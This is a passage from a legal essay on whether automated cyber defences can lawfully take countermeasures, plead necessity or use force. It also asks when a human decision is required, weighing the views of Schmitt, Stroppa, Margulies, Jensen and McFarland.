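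A countermeasure also excuses only breaches of obligations owed to the responsible state. If B's operatives rented their server in state C, shutting it down may breach an obligation to C, and B's wrongdoing does not excuse that breach. The Commission treats incidental losses differently. If a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure and a foreign company goes bankrupt, the company cannot complain unless it has rights of its own in the matter. The ministry's system can roughly locate a server, but attackers choose servers in third countries partly to create this legal difficulty.

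The ministry could avoid C by acting against something else in B. As Schmitt points out, a countermeasure need not target the attacking equipment or even respond in kind, so the ministry could disrupt an unrelated government system to put pressure on B. But this would stop the attack only once B's leaders had noticed the disruption and changed their minds. Acting within a second would gain little, so an official might as well make the decision.

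A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. Officials can settle this condition in advance because, as with non-intervention, it depends on the state's own purpose. The response must still be consistent with that purpose. In the Commission's view, a clearly disproportionate measure may show that the real aim was punishment. The same suspicion would arise if the system kept disabling B's servers after the attack and the dispute had ended.

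Even as a countermeasure, a state may not use force, set aside fundamental human rights or violate the protection of embassies and consulates. Officials can turn some of these prohibitions into fixed limits, such as a list of embassy networks that the system must never enter. The list will be incomplete, because an embassy may also use an ordinary commercial server.

### Proportionality and what code can express

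Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", and the state must also consider how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake. Two cases in the Commission's commentary show how much judgement this can involve.

In 1978 an arbitral tribunal considered France's refusal to let an American airline switch to an aircraft of a different size in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States had responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The suspension was economically more severe than the French refusal, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the tribunal also weighed the importance of the principle to American air transport policy. It described its assessment as "very approximative".

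In the other case, Hungary abandoned a dam project on the Danube in breach of a treaty with Czechoslovakia, which responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Adding up each side's financial losses would not have decided either case.

In her discussion of self-defence, Stroppa concludes from standards like these that software cannot encode qualitative assessments or human judgement. She is more careful about countermeasures, writing that computers cannot yet make the proportionality assessment. Better systems could make this second claim false, whereas the first covers all future software.

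The first claim is too strong. Systems that learn from examples already sort cases by qualities that nobody has written out as rules, so the lack of a formula does not show that software cannot apply a standard. Officials also do not need to encode the whole standard. Stroppa quotes a description of proportionality in this field as a prohibition of excess that does not require the response to match the wrong exactly. If so, a range of responses is acceptable, and officials can choose one well within that range.

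Officials might allow the system to suspend one hostile process on the attacking server for ten minutes, and only while an attacker is destroying equipment that controls the grid. The officials would then have already made the qualitative judgement for a narrow class of cases, and the software would only check whether a case belonged to that class.

The officials' advance judgement works better for the harm the state is suffering than for the harm it is about to cause. The ministry knows its own grid, but not what depends on a process running in B. Stroppa stresses that effects are hard to confine because networks are so interconnected. If the system cannot determine whether the process also serves a hospital, the advance judgement does not cover the case. Her more cautious claim is strongest for a system that chooses its own countermeasure against an unfamiliar network, since it would have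 to do the kind of weighing that the 1978 tribunal found difficult.

Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible. The International Law Commission (2001), in a draft of its commentary, traced this requirement to the treaty-law rule that a state suspending a treaty must do nothing to prevent it from coming back into force. The ministry can largely meet the requirement by choosing tools in advance that, for example, suspend a process instead of erasing a disk. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would let the state take any reversible option, but a few thought it should take the one least likely to aggravate the dispute. If those few are right, the choice may depend on relations with B at the time, which the ministry cannot know when it chooses its tools in advance.

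A state must end a countermeasure once the other state has stopped its wrongful act and made good the damage. It must also suspend the measure if the act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. Stroppa doubts that software can determine when to stop. It can detect that hostile traffic has ceased, but not whether the other state has stopped for good or only paused, or whether it has paid compensation.

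An automatic time limit solves most of this problem. Each response could expire after ten minutes unless an official renews it. The tool could then restart the server by itself, even if the ministry loses its connection. Ending a countermeasure too early may leave the grid exposed, but it does not breach the duty to end it.

### Urgent countermeasures and Article 52

Before an injured state takes countermeasures, Article 52 requires it to call on the responsible state to stop and repair the wrong, and to give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases, it may take the countermeasures "necessary to preserve its rights" without that notice and offer. The Commission had in mind cases where the responsible state withdraws its assets from the injured state's banks in time to avoid a freeze.

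The exception covers only the notice and the offer, so Stroppa holds that the call to stop is still required in an emergency. A system therefore might not be entitled to respond immediately to an incoming attack. She says the duty to make this call is almost unanimously recognised and cites decisions going back to 1928, but notes that the scholar Carlo Focarelli doubts whether customary law contains it. She also argues that states may take urgent countermeasures only on an ad hoc basis, and that current software cannot judge whether a case is urgent.

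Schmitt mentions both steps but concentrates on notice. He accepts that an absolute duty to give notice would rule out automatic responses, but the states that had addressed the issue by 2020, when he wrote, strongly opposed such a duty. France, the Netherlands and the United States objected to a duty where notice could make the countermeasure less effective, and the United Kingdom where it could reveal sensitive capabilities. Schmitt concludes that a state may act without notice if it can make a "cogent argument" that it had to. His example is an attack on critical infrastructure that the defender can defeat only by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the attacking state's systems.

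Stroppa adopts the same test as Schmitt, so their views are closer than their conclusions suggest. She asks whether the system can judge the urgency when it acts, while Schmitt asks whether the state can justify having acted without notice.

Stroppa has the better reading of Article 52 on the call to stop, but her argument that urgent measures must be ad hoc is weaker. She relies on the Commission's statement that temporary measures, such as freezing assets, could qualify "depending on the circumstances". This makes a measure's lawfulness depend on the facts of the case, but it does not require a person to examine those facts before every response.

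A standing trigger could therefore satisfy the test if it covers only urgent cases. For example, it might let the system act only when an intruder is destroying the grid's controllers, blocking and isolation have failed, and the remaining controllers will be lost within minutes. The state would still have to show afterwards that the particular case was urgent. The response would fail the test if engineers could have saved the grid by unplugging one cable, even if the trigger had been carefully drafted.

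If the ministry also automated the call to stop, the system could send a prepared demand to B's foreign ministry a millisecond before shutting down the server. That would keep the steps in order but defeat the purpose of the procedure, which the Commission describes as giving the other state notice of the claim and some opportunity to respond. The demand would also have to go to the right state, which raises the problem of attribution again.

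A state can more easily justify countermeasures without a fresh demand if the two governments are already in dispute. The Commission notes that long negotiations usually precede countermeasures, and that a state which has already presented its claim need not do so again. If the ministry's government has attributed earlier attacks on the grid to B and demanded that they stop, it has a good argument for answering the next attack in the same campaign without repeating the demand. It has no such argument for a first attack by an unknown attacker, although a response within seconds may seem most valuable then.

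The procedure is less of an obstacle when a person launches the countermeasure and software only carries it out. Schmitt also counts this as a use of autonomous capabilities. An official can make the demand, wait for an answer and review the evidence before releasing the software, which then only has to stay within the limits on harm, location and time.

### The plea of necessity

To plead necessity, a state need not show who attacked it or that anyone committed a wrongful act, the two facts that the system is least able to establish. The attacker can be a criminal or remain unknown. Necessity can also excuse a breach towards a state that did nothing wrong. If an unidentified attacker is destroying the grid from a rented server in C, the ministry cannot justify the shutdown to C as a countermeasure, but it may be able to plead necessity.

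Schmitt values the plea of necessity because it fills these gaps and makes an unexpected effect in a third country less likely to be unlawful. Stroppa agrees that autonomous systems seem better suited to necessity than to countermeasures in these respects. The other conditions for necessity, however, are strict.

The attack must threaten an essential interest, which the Tallinn Manual's experts describe as one of "fundamental and great importance" to the state. They had in mind attacks on critical infrastructure that could severely harm security, the economy, public health, safety or the environment. Schmitt adds that an attack on important infrastructure does not always gravely threaten an essential interest. For example, malware in the canteen tills of a nuclear power station does not endanger the public.

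Officials could list essential interests in advance, such as the electricity supply to hospitals. Stroppa objects that nobody can prejudge whether an interest is essential, because that depends on the context. A list can still serve as a filter if the system acts only to protect interests on it, and only when the remaining conditions are also met.

The peril must be grave and imminent. According to the Commission's commentary, which Stroppa quotes, the state must establish the peril objectively, and a mere possibility is not enough. Because the harm has not yet happened, the defender has to predict it from the evidence reasonably available. Software can count the failing controllers and estimate when the power will go out, perhaps better than an analyst can. But how serious a blackout would be depends on matters outside the network, such as the weather and how much fuel the hospitals have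 for their generators.

The breach must also be the only way to protect the interest, so the plea fails if any other lawful means would work. This condition alone rules out the plea for the theft of the ministry's files, because cutting the connection stops the copying. In the attack on the grid, the system can try blocking and isolation and record whether they fail, but it cannot easily determine whether the hosting company would have switched off the server after a telephone call. Officials can find out beforehand whether engineers could run the grid by hand.

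A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The ministry's officials are better placed than its software to determine whether the grid operator ignored warnings about the flaw that let the attacker in. They can check this before they allow the system to act on the plea, but they may discover further neglect during an attack. Some obligations exclude the plea altogether, and lawyers can identify those in advance.

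Finally, the response must not seriously impair an essential interest of another affected state or of the international community. Losing one clinic's bookings for ten minutes probably would not do so, but disabling C's ambulance dispatch might. In Schmitt's view, failing to foresee such an effect is again no excuse. The system is poorly equipped to check this condition because it rarely has information about who else depends on the server.

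Schmitt nevertheless thinks an automated response could be lawful on grounds of necessity if its makers programmed it very carefully. Stroppa thinks software is unlikely to meet the conditions. She also cites a 2019 statement by the French armed forces ministry that invoking necessity against a cyber operation is a discretionary political decision, which the state must take case by case and never systematically.

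### Lack of ability and lack of authority

The French objection would remain even if the software made no mistakes. People give two reasons for keeping a person in these decisions, often without distinguishing them. One is that software lacks the ability to make the judgement well enough. The other is that it lacks the authority, because the decision belongs to an official who must answer for it, even if software would have reached the same result. When Stroppa writes that systems lack "situational awareness and human judgement", she is mostly describing a lack of ability.

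If a system could attribute attacks as accurately as the best intelligence service, the risk of naming the wrong state would no longer be a reason to keep a person involved. A government might still want a minister to decide whether to treat a neighbour as a wrongdoer, because the neighbour may retaliate or end talks on another subject.

The ministry has to deal differently with a lack of ability and a lack of authority. It can overcome a lack of ability with better software, a narrower rule, or test results showing that the system is accurate enough for the task. Because software improves, Stroppa's findings on ability need regular review. Only an official's decision can supply authority, however good the software becomes.

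The Articles on State Responsibility set out the conditions that must hold before a state may take a countermeasure or plead necessity, but they do not specify which official must check them. The case for an accountable decision-maker therefore rests mainly on other grounds, such as a government's declared policy, its constitution or the risk of escalation. In a chapter of the collection edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, the American law professor Ashley Deeks examines whether cyber autonomy undercuts democratic accountability. Schmitt's remark about dilemmas of fact is a persuasive account of the international rules, but it does not establish who has the authority to decide.

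Predicting what a response will damage, confirming that an attack has stopped and testing whether a block has failed all depend on ability. Demanding that another government stop depends on authority, because whoever makes the demand speaks for the state. Deciding which national interests are essential also depends on authority. Legal attribution and proportionality require both ability and authority. For attribution, finding out who ordered an attack takes ability, but acting on the finding is a political step. For proportionality, measuring damage takes ability, but the tribunal in the air routes case also weighed the importance of American policy, and governments decide their own policies.

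It is less clear whether an official can exercise this authority in advance. A minister who approves one brief response to one kind of attack on one power grid has made a real decision about that case, but does not yet know which state the server will be in, or whether that state will be an ally or a rival in the middle of a crisis. France insists on deciding case by case, which suggests that it would not accept advance approval for responses justified by necessity.

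Advance approval is more convincing for a countermeasure in an existing dispute, where the minister knows which state is involved and what has passed between the two governments. It is least convincing for necessity, because when the attacker is unknown, the minister may also not know at the time of signing which state will bear the harm. Necessity had seemed to suit a machine because a state can plead it without identifying the attacker.

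The table shows how the ministry can settle each condition and why it may still need a person.

| Ground | Condition | How the ministry can settle it | Reason for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | The response breaks no obligation | In advance, by checking each action and the relevant treaties | Ability, if the effects are uncertain |
| Countermeasure | A prior wrongful act | Officials classify attacks in advance and software detects plain cases; a person decides borderline cases | Ability |
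| Countermeasure | Legal attribution | At the time, unless officials have already attributed a continuing campaign | Both |
| Countermeasure | Effects that breach no duty to a third state | Software checks the location roughly; a person decides if it is uncertain | Ability |
| Countermeasure | The purpose of securing compliance | In advance, in the terms of the rule | Authority |
| Countermeasure | Respect for obligations that countermeasures cannot set aside | Partly in advance, with fixed limits and lists of protected systems | Ability |
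| Countermeasure | Proportionality | In advance for a mild response to a narrow class of attacks; otherwise at the time | Both |
| Countermeasure | Reversibility as far as possible | In advance, by choosing and testing the tool | Ability |
| Countermeasure | Termination | In advance, with a short time limit; a person decides on renewal | Both |
| Countermeasure | The call to stop | In advance if the claim is already before the other state; otherwise at the time | Authority |
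| Countermeasure | Notice and an offer to negotiate, unless the case is urgent | At the time; a narrow trigger may identify some urgent cases | Authority for the notice, ability for judging urgency |
| Necessity | An essential interest | Officials list candidates in advance; the context may change the answer | Authority |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril | Software measures the technical part; a person judges the wider consequences | Ability |
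| Necessity | No other way to protect the interest | Software tests technical alternatives; officials examine the others | Ability |
| Necessity | No contribution by the state itself | Mostly in advance, by reviewing the state's own security failures | Ability |
| Necessity | An obligation that allows the plea | In advance, by legal review | Neither, once lawyers have checked |
| Necessity | No serious harm to the essential interests of others | At the time, unless officials already know what depends on the server | Both |
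| Necessity | The decision to invoke the plea | At the time, on the French view | Authority |

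## Responses that amount to force, and defence during armed conflict

If the ministry's system responded to the attack on the power grid by wrecking the controllers of a power station in state B, that would be a use of force. A countermeasure cannot lawfully involve force, and the plea of necessity is very unlikely to excuse it. Unless B consented or the UN Security Council authorised the operation, the ministry's state would have to rely on self-defence, the right that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves for a state that suffers an armed attack.

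During a war, international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, also applies. It limits what the parties may attack and how much harm they may do to civilians. It binds both sides equally, so a state that is right to defend itself can still break it. An automated defence may therefore have to meet one set of conditions before it uses force and another each time it strikes a target.

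### When a cyber operation is an armed attack

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice described armed attacks as the gravest forms of the use of force and distinguished them from lesser forms by their scale and effects. So for most states, an operation can be an unlawful use of force without giving the victim a right to respond with force. Margulies (2020) notes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that the United States does not recognise this distinction.

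An attack that blacks out a region and kills hospital patients would very probably qualify under either approach, and the theft of the ministry's files would not. Lawyers disagree about operations that do great harm without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The Tallinn Manual's experts were divided over an operation that makes a major stock exchange crash. Some thought it could not be an armed attack because it caused no injury or physical damage, while others considered the extent of the effects, whatever their kind. The French armed forces ministry took the broader view in 2019 by including considerable economic damage in its test. Officials have to choose between these views before anyone can write a trigger for the software.

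Margulies argues that the victim of a series of small, related attacks may add them together and respond to the total, though he acknowledges that some authorities require the attacks to be growing in scale. Software could keep the running total, but someone first has to establish that the same state was behind all the attacks. States also disagree about whether a group acting without any state's backing can commit an armed attack.

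Mistakes have more serious consequences here than in responses short of force. If the system misclassifies a criminal intrusion as an armed attack and destroys equipment in B, the ministry's state has used force unlawfully. If the damage is grave enough, B acquires its own right of self-defence.

### Necessity, proportionality and immediacy

Even after an armed attack, force is lawful only if it is necessary, that is, if firewalls and measures short of force would not be enough. Margulies compares two operations by an imaginary state, Ruritania, against its neighbour Arcadia. In one, Ruritania launches an all-out cyber attack on Arcadia's power grid, and Arcadia may have no time to investigate whether its firewalls have held. In the other, Ruritania emails a power plant's maintenance staff malware that could disable the plant's controls. Arcadia has time to warn the staff and have the company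 search its network, so immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

For the all-out attack, he would let Arcadia do part of the assessment beforehand. It could test its passive defences and milder responses, and use the results to set the software's triggers. This is sensible, but the tests would cover only the attacks and remedies that the testers thought of.

Proportionality in self-defence limits force to what is needed to end the attack and prevent further ones. Countermeasures, by contrast, must be proportionate to the injury. Margulies adds that defensive force will often be roughly similar in scale to the attack. If Ruritania damaged machinery in an Arcadian defence plant, he would let Arcadia damage the control systems of several Ruritanian defence plants or briefly cut the power to Ruritania's military, but not destroy the national grid. Officials could write limits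 like these into the system. Limiting the effects on third countries would be harder, because their companies may rely on servers in Ruritania.

He would also allow the victim a "margin of appreciation", a tolerance for effects somewhat larger than strictly needed, if it had taken feasible precautions. He relies on the 1978 air routes case, in which the tribunal accepted an approximate assessment. But that case concerned suspended flights, so it offers weak support for a similar tolerance in the use of force, where an excessive response may kill people.

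Immediacy means that the response must come soon enough to count as defence and not revenge. A state may take a reasonable time to identify the attacker and prepare, so the condition does not require a response within seconds. The argument for machine speed therefore depends on whether a faster response would prevent damage. If the attacker has already destroyed the controllers and left, an automatic strike would not prevent that damage, and officials have time to consider whether another attack is likely. Article 51 also requires the state to report its measures to the Security Council immediately, which would be difficult if its officials did not yet know about the strike.

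### Acting before an attack lands

Article 51 refers to cases where an armed attack "occurs". Many states hold that they may also act against an imminent attack, but others disagree. The classic test comes from a dispute over a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline*. In 1841 US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be overwhelming and leave "no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would let a state act in its last window of opportunity, when the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim could not defend itself effectively if it waited.

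Imminence is the hardest part of self-defence to automate, although Webster's phrase may seem to describe a task for software. If the ministry finds foreign malware in the grid's controllers, analysis of the code may show that it could shut down the power, but not whether B's government has decided to use it, is keeping it for a future crisis, or put it there to spy. The system would also have to apply the scale-and-effects test to predicted damage, because none has happened yet, and then judge that no later opportunity to act would be good enough.

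An early warning usually leaves time for other measures, as with the emails to the power plant. If the malware is in the ministry's own network, engineers or the system itself can remove it, and if they succeed, force is unnecessary. If the malware has started to destroy controllers, the attack has already begun. In the few remaining cases, the defender knows that a grave attack will begin within seconds and cannot stop it from within its own networks.

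The defender would probably need existing access to the attacker's systems to know that much. Margulies imagines that Arcadia has planted software in the government networks of another state, Pacifica. The software learns how those networks operate, detects that Pacifica has begun an attack, and responds at a similar scale. He argues that the earlier observation would help Arcadia avoid blaming the wrong state. But even this favourable example does not support leaving a pre-emptive use of force to software, because the attack has already started. Pacifica might also discover the software first and reasonably take it for preparation for an attack by Arcadia. If both states had automated the decision, each could treat the other's precaution as an imminent attack.

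### What counts as an attack during armed conflict

In humanitarian law, "attack" has a different and much broader meaning than "armed attack". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A hack-back can therefore be an attack even if its only purpose is to stop another attack.

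The Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Lawyers disagree about operations that only stop a computer from working. Most of the manual's experts counted this as damage if the owner would have to replace physical parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers any operation designed to disable a computer an attack. France also counts operations that cause a temporary and reversible loss of service, while Israel requires that physical damage be expected. The ICRC and France would therefore treat shutting down an enemy server for ten minutes as an attack, but Israel would not unless physical damage was expected.

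This disagreement is likely to last. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, expected no new treaty or customary rule on the subject in the foreseeable future, only gradual changes in how states interpret existing law.

Some duties apply only to attacks, but the parties must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and must respect and protect hospitals. A state that defines "attack" narrowly therefore cannot assume that its software may interrupt a hospital's systems.

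### What an attacker must know and do

Distinction allows the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

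Article 57 of the Protocol turns these principles into precautions, which *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) examines clause by clause. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. In the Tallinn Manual's version, this includes checking that the target has no special protection. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if a change in circumstances would make it unlawful. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

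A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Feasibility limits the duty to verify targets and the duty to take precautions in choosing weapons, but not the ban on disproportionate attacks. Lack of time to assess what a strike will do to civilians does not entitle an attacker to carry it out.

Each duty requires different information. Verifying the target requires knowing who uses a server and for what. Assessing proportionality requires knowing how disabling the server would help the military operation and how it would harm civilians. A network defence system may have good data on incoming traffic but none on the wider battle. Circumstances can also change after planning, and the Tallinn experts read "constant care" as requiring awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation.

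### Whether a person must make the judgement

The ICRC holds that these rules require people to make context-specific judgements, and that AI systems used in attacks must enable combatants to make them. Jensen thinks the focus should be on whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law, rather than on the amount of human control. He finds no consensus among states that the law requires human judgement. In 2019, Germany and Greece supported some degree of human control, while the United Kingdom said that direct human involvement in every detailed action might not be practical or desirable. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, denied that there was anything "intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually.

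Jensen proposes that the law should demand the best possible application of its rules, whether by a person or a machine. He supports this with the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot dropping a bomb in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target and has not checked the intelligence, but relies on the aircraft's systems and the staff who approved the target. On Jensen's reading, responsibility extends to commanders and to the people who develop, review and approve a weapon, so using an autonomous weapon need not leave a gap in accountability.

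The example is persuasive for the pilot, but less so for automated defence, because a team that included a lawyer had reviewed the pilot's target before the flight. A system that selects the source of an unexpected attack may strike a server that no such team has considered. The comparison supports automated strikes only on targets that people have already validated, and only while their information is still current.

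Jensen's conclusion is also conditional. He accepts that the technology of 2020 lacked humanlike judgement, and he requires any autonomous weapon to be able to apply every rule in Article 57. Software has improved since then, and a state may be able to show that its software performs some of the assessments Article 57 requires well. But the absence of a general rule requiring human control does not show that a particular system can comply.

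McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, also finds no explicit rule on the type or degree of human intervention, but infers a minimum from the duties people bear. Those responsible for an attack must remain able in practice to meet their obligations, so they need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour and surroundings, and enough ability to change that behaviour when circumstances require it.

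This minimum does not always require constant supervision. McFarland points out that some missiles cannot be steered in flight and that armed forces may leave mines unattended for long periods. He treats the requirement as risk management. The responsible person must watch for and be able to respond to developments that unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, such as a situation the software's developers did not prepare it for. The worst case is a runaway failure that nobody can stop.

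The difference between Jensen and McFarland matters most for the duty to cancel an attack. Jensen would accept software that detects a change in circumstances and stops itself, as long as it can also act on outside evidence. McFarland emphasises the responsible person's ability to intervene. Suppose a hospital moves its patient monitoring onto a military server overnight. Software that can recognise the new traffic might correctly stop the attack. If the traffic is encrypted, the only warning may be a telephone call to an officer, who then needs a way to stop it. McFarland's approach is safer here because it also covers changes the software cannot detect.

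Stroppa argues that the degree of human control in armed conflict should vary with the software, the circumstances and the environment. She would require less control over a program that follows fixed rules than over one that learns, and less in a stable environment than in a changing one. In a planned attack on a validated target, she would require that a person be able to recheck the target in case of doubt, update the proportionality assessment and cancel the attack. She is strictest about defences that react to an unexpected attack, which is when defenders most want speed, and would require real-time human control over them at all times.

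Stroppa allows a narrow exception for attacks without real-time control. The target must be military, validated beforehand and easy to identify from technical data. It must have no connection to civilian infrastructure, and the surroundings must be predictable enough to rule out civilian harm with certainty. The software must be reliable and stop when there is doubt. She thinks such cases are rare because civilians and armed forces share most cyber infrastructure.

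Schmitt, by contrast, predicts that if attacks happen too fast for human defenders, armed forces will come to regard human involvement as "infeasible" and rely on it less, "like it or not". This forecast may well be right, but as a legal argument it would have a limit, because infeasibility can excuse the lack of a supervisor but not an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive. If nobody has assessed the target beforehand and the software cannot do so, the system must limit itself to measures that are not attacks, such as blocking traffic at its own boundary.

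Stroppa also accepts that human control counts as a precaution only when it effectively reduces the risk of harm. A person who sees the alert after the server has gone down does not reduce that risk. Her standard therefore implies that the state must either delay the strike until someone can assess it or not automate it.

### Precautions before and after a response

Margulies accepts that software will often have to respond before a person can, and proposes duties that apply before and after the response, which he groups as reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. Humanitarian law already requires feasible precautions, and he would extend that duty to self-defence and countermeasures in peacetime, though he acknowledges that this is partly a proposal for what the law should become.

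Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's networks before any attack, so that the system does not respond blindly. Margulies holds that states must spy for this purpose where feasible, even if an agent has to enter another country to insert a memory stick. Good maps would certainly reduce mistakes. But the Tallinn Manual's experts did not agree on whether such an agent violates sovereignty, and it is hard to require a precaution that may be unlawful in peacetime.

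Coordination means using more than one method or sensor, so that one can catch another's errors. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down because the single sensor it relied on exaggerated the risk of a stall. In cyber defence, one program might classify a server by its traffic and another by its code. An enemy who disguised a military network as a civilian one would then have to deceive both. The benefit is smaller if both programs learned from the same faulty data.

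Margulies proposes that a state help repair unintended damage, for example by sending the owner of an affected system a software patch. If the two states were enemies, it could work through a neutral organisation. Margulies concedes that this is the least practicable of his proposals and the furthest from existing law. A patch also does not undo harm that has already occurred, such as the death of a patient during an outage.

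Review means investigating how the software performed, with enough independence from the chain of command and enough technical expertise to find the cause of an error. This is difficult for neural networks, which combine so many variables across successive layers that their decisions are hard to explain in words. Margulies suggests changing the inputs one at a time to see which ones alter the result. Engineers could also build a simpler model that reproduces the network's decisions in a readable form. Either method might show, for example, that the system struck a hospital's server because it gave too much weight to encrypted traffic, and the engineers could then retrain it. But explaining a strike afterwards does not replace the assessment that the law requires beforehand.

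### What a weapons review can show

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers dispute whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states, but the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, conducts reviews under its own directives.

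A weapon can pass review even if some uses of it are unlawful. Margulies describes the threshold as low, because a state need only find that some use complies. A tool that disables servers might pass because the state could use it lawfully against an isolated air-defence network. Passing on that basis is little evidence that the state could lawfully use the tool against a server that civilians share. Some cyber tools may not count as weapons under Article 36, which also does not cover countermeasures in peacetime.

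The review is most useful if it attaches conditions to the approval. Reviewers can examine how the tool identifies a target, how it fails, how an operator can stop it and what happens if it loses its connection. They have to foresee its normal and expected uses, but not every misuse. For an automated defence, expected use should include handling false alarms and misleading traffic, since the enemy will try to produce both.

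If software changes after it is approved, the earlier tests become weaker evidence of how it will behave. Suppose reviewers test a program that distinguishes military servers from civilian ones, and the developers then retrain it every week on new traffic. Its purpose stays the same, but it may begin to classify the same server differently from the version that was tested. Jensen accepts that systems that learn or adapt need repeated reviews, and Stroppa notes that a modification that alters a weapon's function requires a new review.

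The state therefore has to define beforehand which changes reopen the review. Giving the system the power to disable servers should reopen it, while adding a known malware file to a detection list probably should not. Retraining is less clear, because a small change in the data can produce a large change in behaviour. The state could freeze the program after approval, or it could let only the detection methods learn, keep the permitted responses fixed, and repeat the safety tests before each new version goes into use. If a version fails, the old one stays in use or the system loses its power to act outside the network.

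Armed forces also have little time to review cyber weapons. Schmitt notes that they may have to write code at short notice to exploit a particular flaw, outside the usual procedures for acquiring weapons. Reviewers could approve the delivery method and the limits on its effects in advance, then examine only the new code. But if the new code could have effects they have not examined, the earlier approval does not cover it.

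### A server that a military unit and a hospital share

Suppose state A is at war with state B, and A's automated defence protects a radar network. As drones approach, one of B's military units launches an attack that begins to blind the radars. The attack comes from a server in B that a hospital also uses. The defence can disable the whole server.

The rules that apply depend partly on whose server it is. If it belongs to an ordinary hosting company, the unit's use can make it a military objective, and A must weigh the expected harm to the hospital's patients when assessing proportionality. If it is part of the hospital's own medical system, it has special protection. It loses that protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian function, and normally only after B fails to heed a warning from A. A system that strikes within a second gives B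 no real opportunity to heed one.

| Fact to establish | Why it matters | How state A could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the server and where it is | A hospital's own system has special protection, and a neutral state's territory raises further legal limits | Address records may help, but ownership may require intelligence |
| What the military unit uses it for | The use must contribute effectively to military action | Software can detect the attack on the radars |
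| What the hospital uses it for | Losing appointment records differs from losing patient monitoring | Advance mapping, possibly supplemented by human sources |
| Whether the hospital has a backup | A backup may prevent injury or death | Intelligence, since network traffic may not show it |
| What the command will do to the server | A pause may be harmless where deleted data would not be | Tests on a similar machine |
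| What the strike would achieve | This is the military advantage in the proportionality assessment | Commanders who know what the radars protect |
| Whether a milder measure would work | A must choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm | Software can try blocking first |

The strike is probably lawful if A knows that the hospital keeps only appointment records there, that a ten-minute shutdown will not harm patients, and that the radars are protecting a city. If the server also runs intensive-care monitors without a backup, several patients may die. A commander would have to weigh those deaths against the military advantage of restoring the radars, and blocking the traffic or stopping only the hostile process would be much easier to justify. If A doesn't know what the hospital uses the server for, the system has no basis for assessing proportionality.

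A can build several precautions into the software. The system should first try to block the traffic, then to stop the single hostile process, and consider acting against the whole server only if both fail. A can also bar it from acting against listed medical addresses or any server whose users it cannot identify. The list of medical addresses will never be complete, but the ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem, a machine-readable marker that would let software recognise protected medical systems. The emblem was still a prototype when Stroppa described it.

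The approval for each target should expire unless someone renews it, because the server's users may change. Stuxnet deactivated after its expiry date of 24 June 2012. The shutdown also needs a short time limit, as with a countermeasure. Before the strike, a second program should check for signs of medical use and cancel the strike if its result differs from the first program's.

These measures make an automatic strike defensible only against a server that people have already mapped and assessed, and only while that assessment still holds. If the server is unfamiliar and a hospital may be using it, the system can keep blocking traffic and protect the radars as well as it can, but a commander has to decide whether to disable the server.

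## Working out whether there is time for a human decision

A rule that reserves a decision for a commander works only if the commander can make it before the harm occurs. The same is true of officials in peacetime. A person has time to decide on a defensive action if:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm*

Time to detect is the time between the intruder's entry and an alarm that somebody takes seriously. The ministry can estimate it from past incidents and from exercises in which its own testers break in without warning the analysts.

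Time to decide runs from that alarm to an official's approval or refusal. It includes finding the official, explaining the situation and checking the facts the law requires for that action, so it differs between actions. Approving a block may take five minutes, while approving a countermeasure may take weeks if nobody has yet attributed the attack. Drills can measure how long the shorter procedures take.

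The time to act runs from approval until the action takes effect. Software can isolate a machine in seconds, but a foreign hosting company may need hours to answer a request to switch off a server.

The time until serious harm also starts when the intruder gets in, and it is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the attacker. The ministry has to specify the harm first, since an intruder might reach the payroll files in ten minutes but the power grid's controllers only after a day. Testers can time each route through the network, and engineers can estimate how long the grid would keep running once controllers began to fail.

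The ministry should compare a high estimate of its own response time with a low estimate of the time the attack will take. If officials usually answer within 30 minutes but take three hours on a Sunday night, three hours is the safer figure, because an attacker can choose Sunday night.

Automating approval saves only the time a person would take to decide, so it cannot prevent damage that occurs before the alarm. A shortage of time does not make an automatic response lawful, though it may excuse some procedural steps, as with urgent countermeasures.

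### Evidence on attack speed

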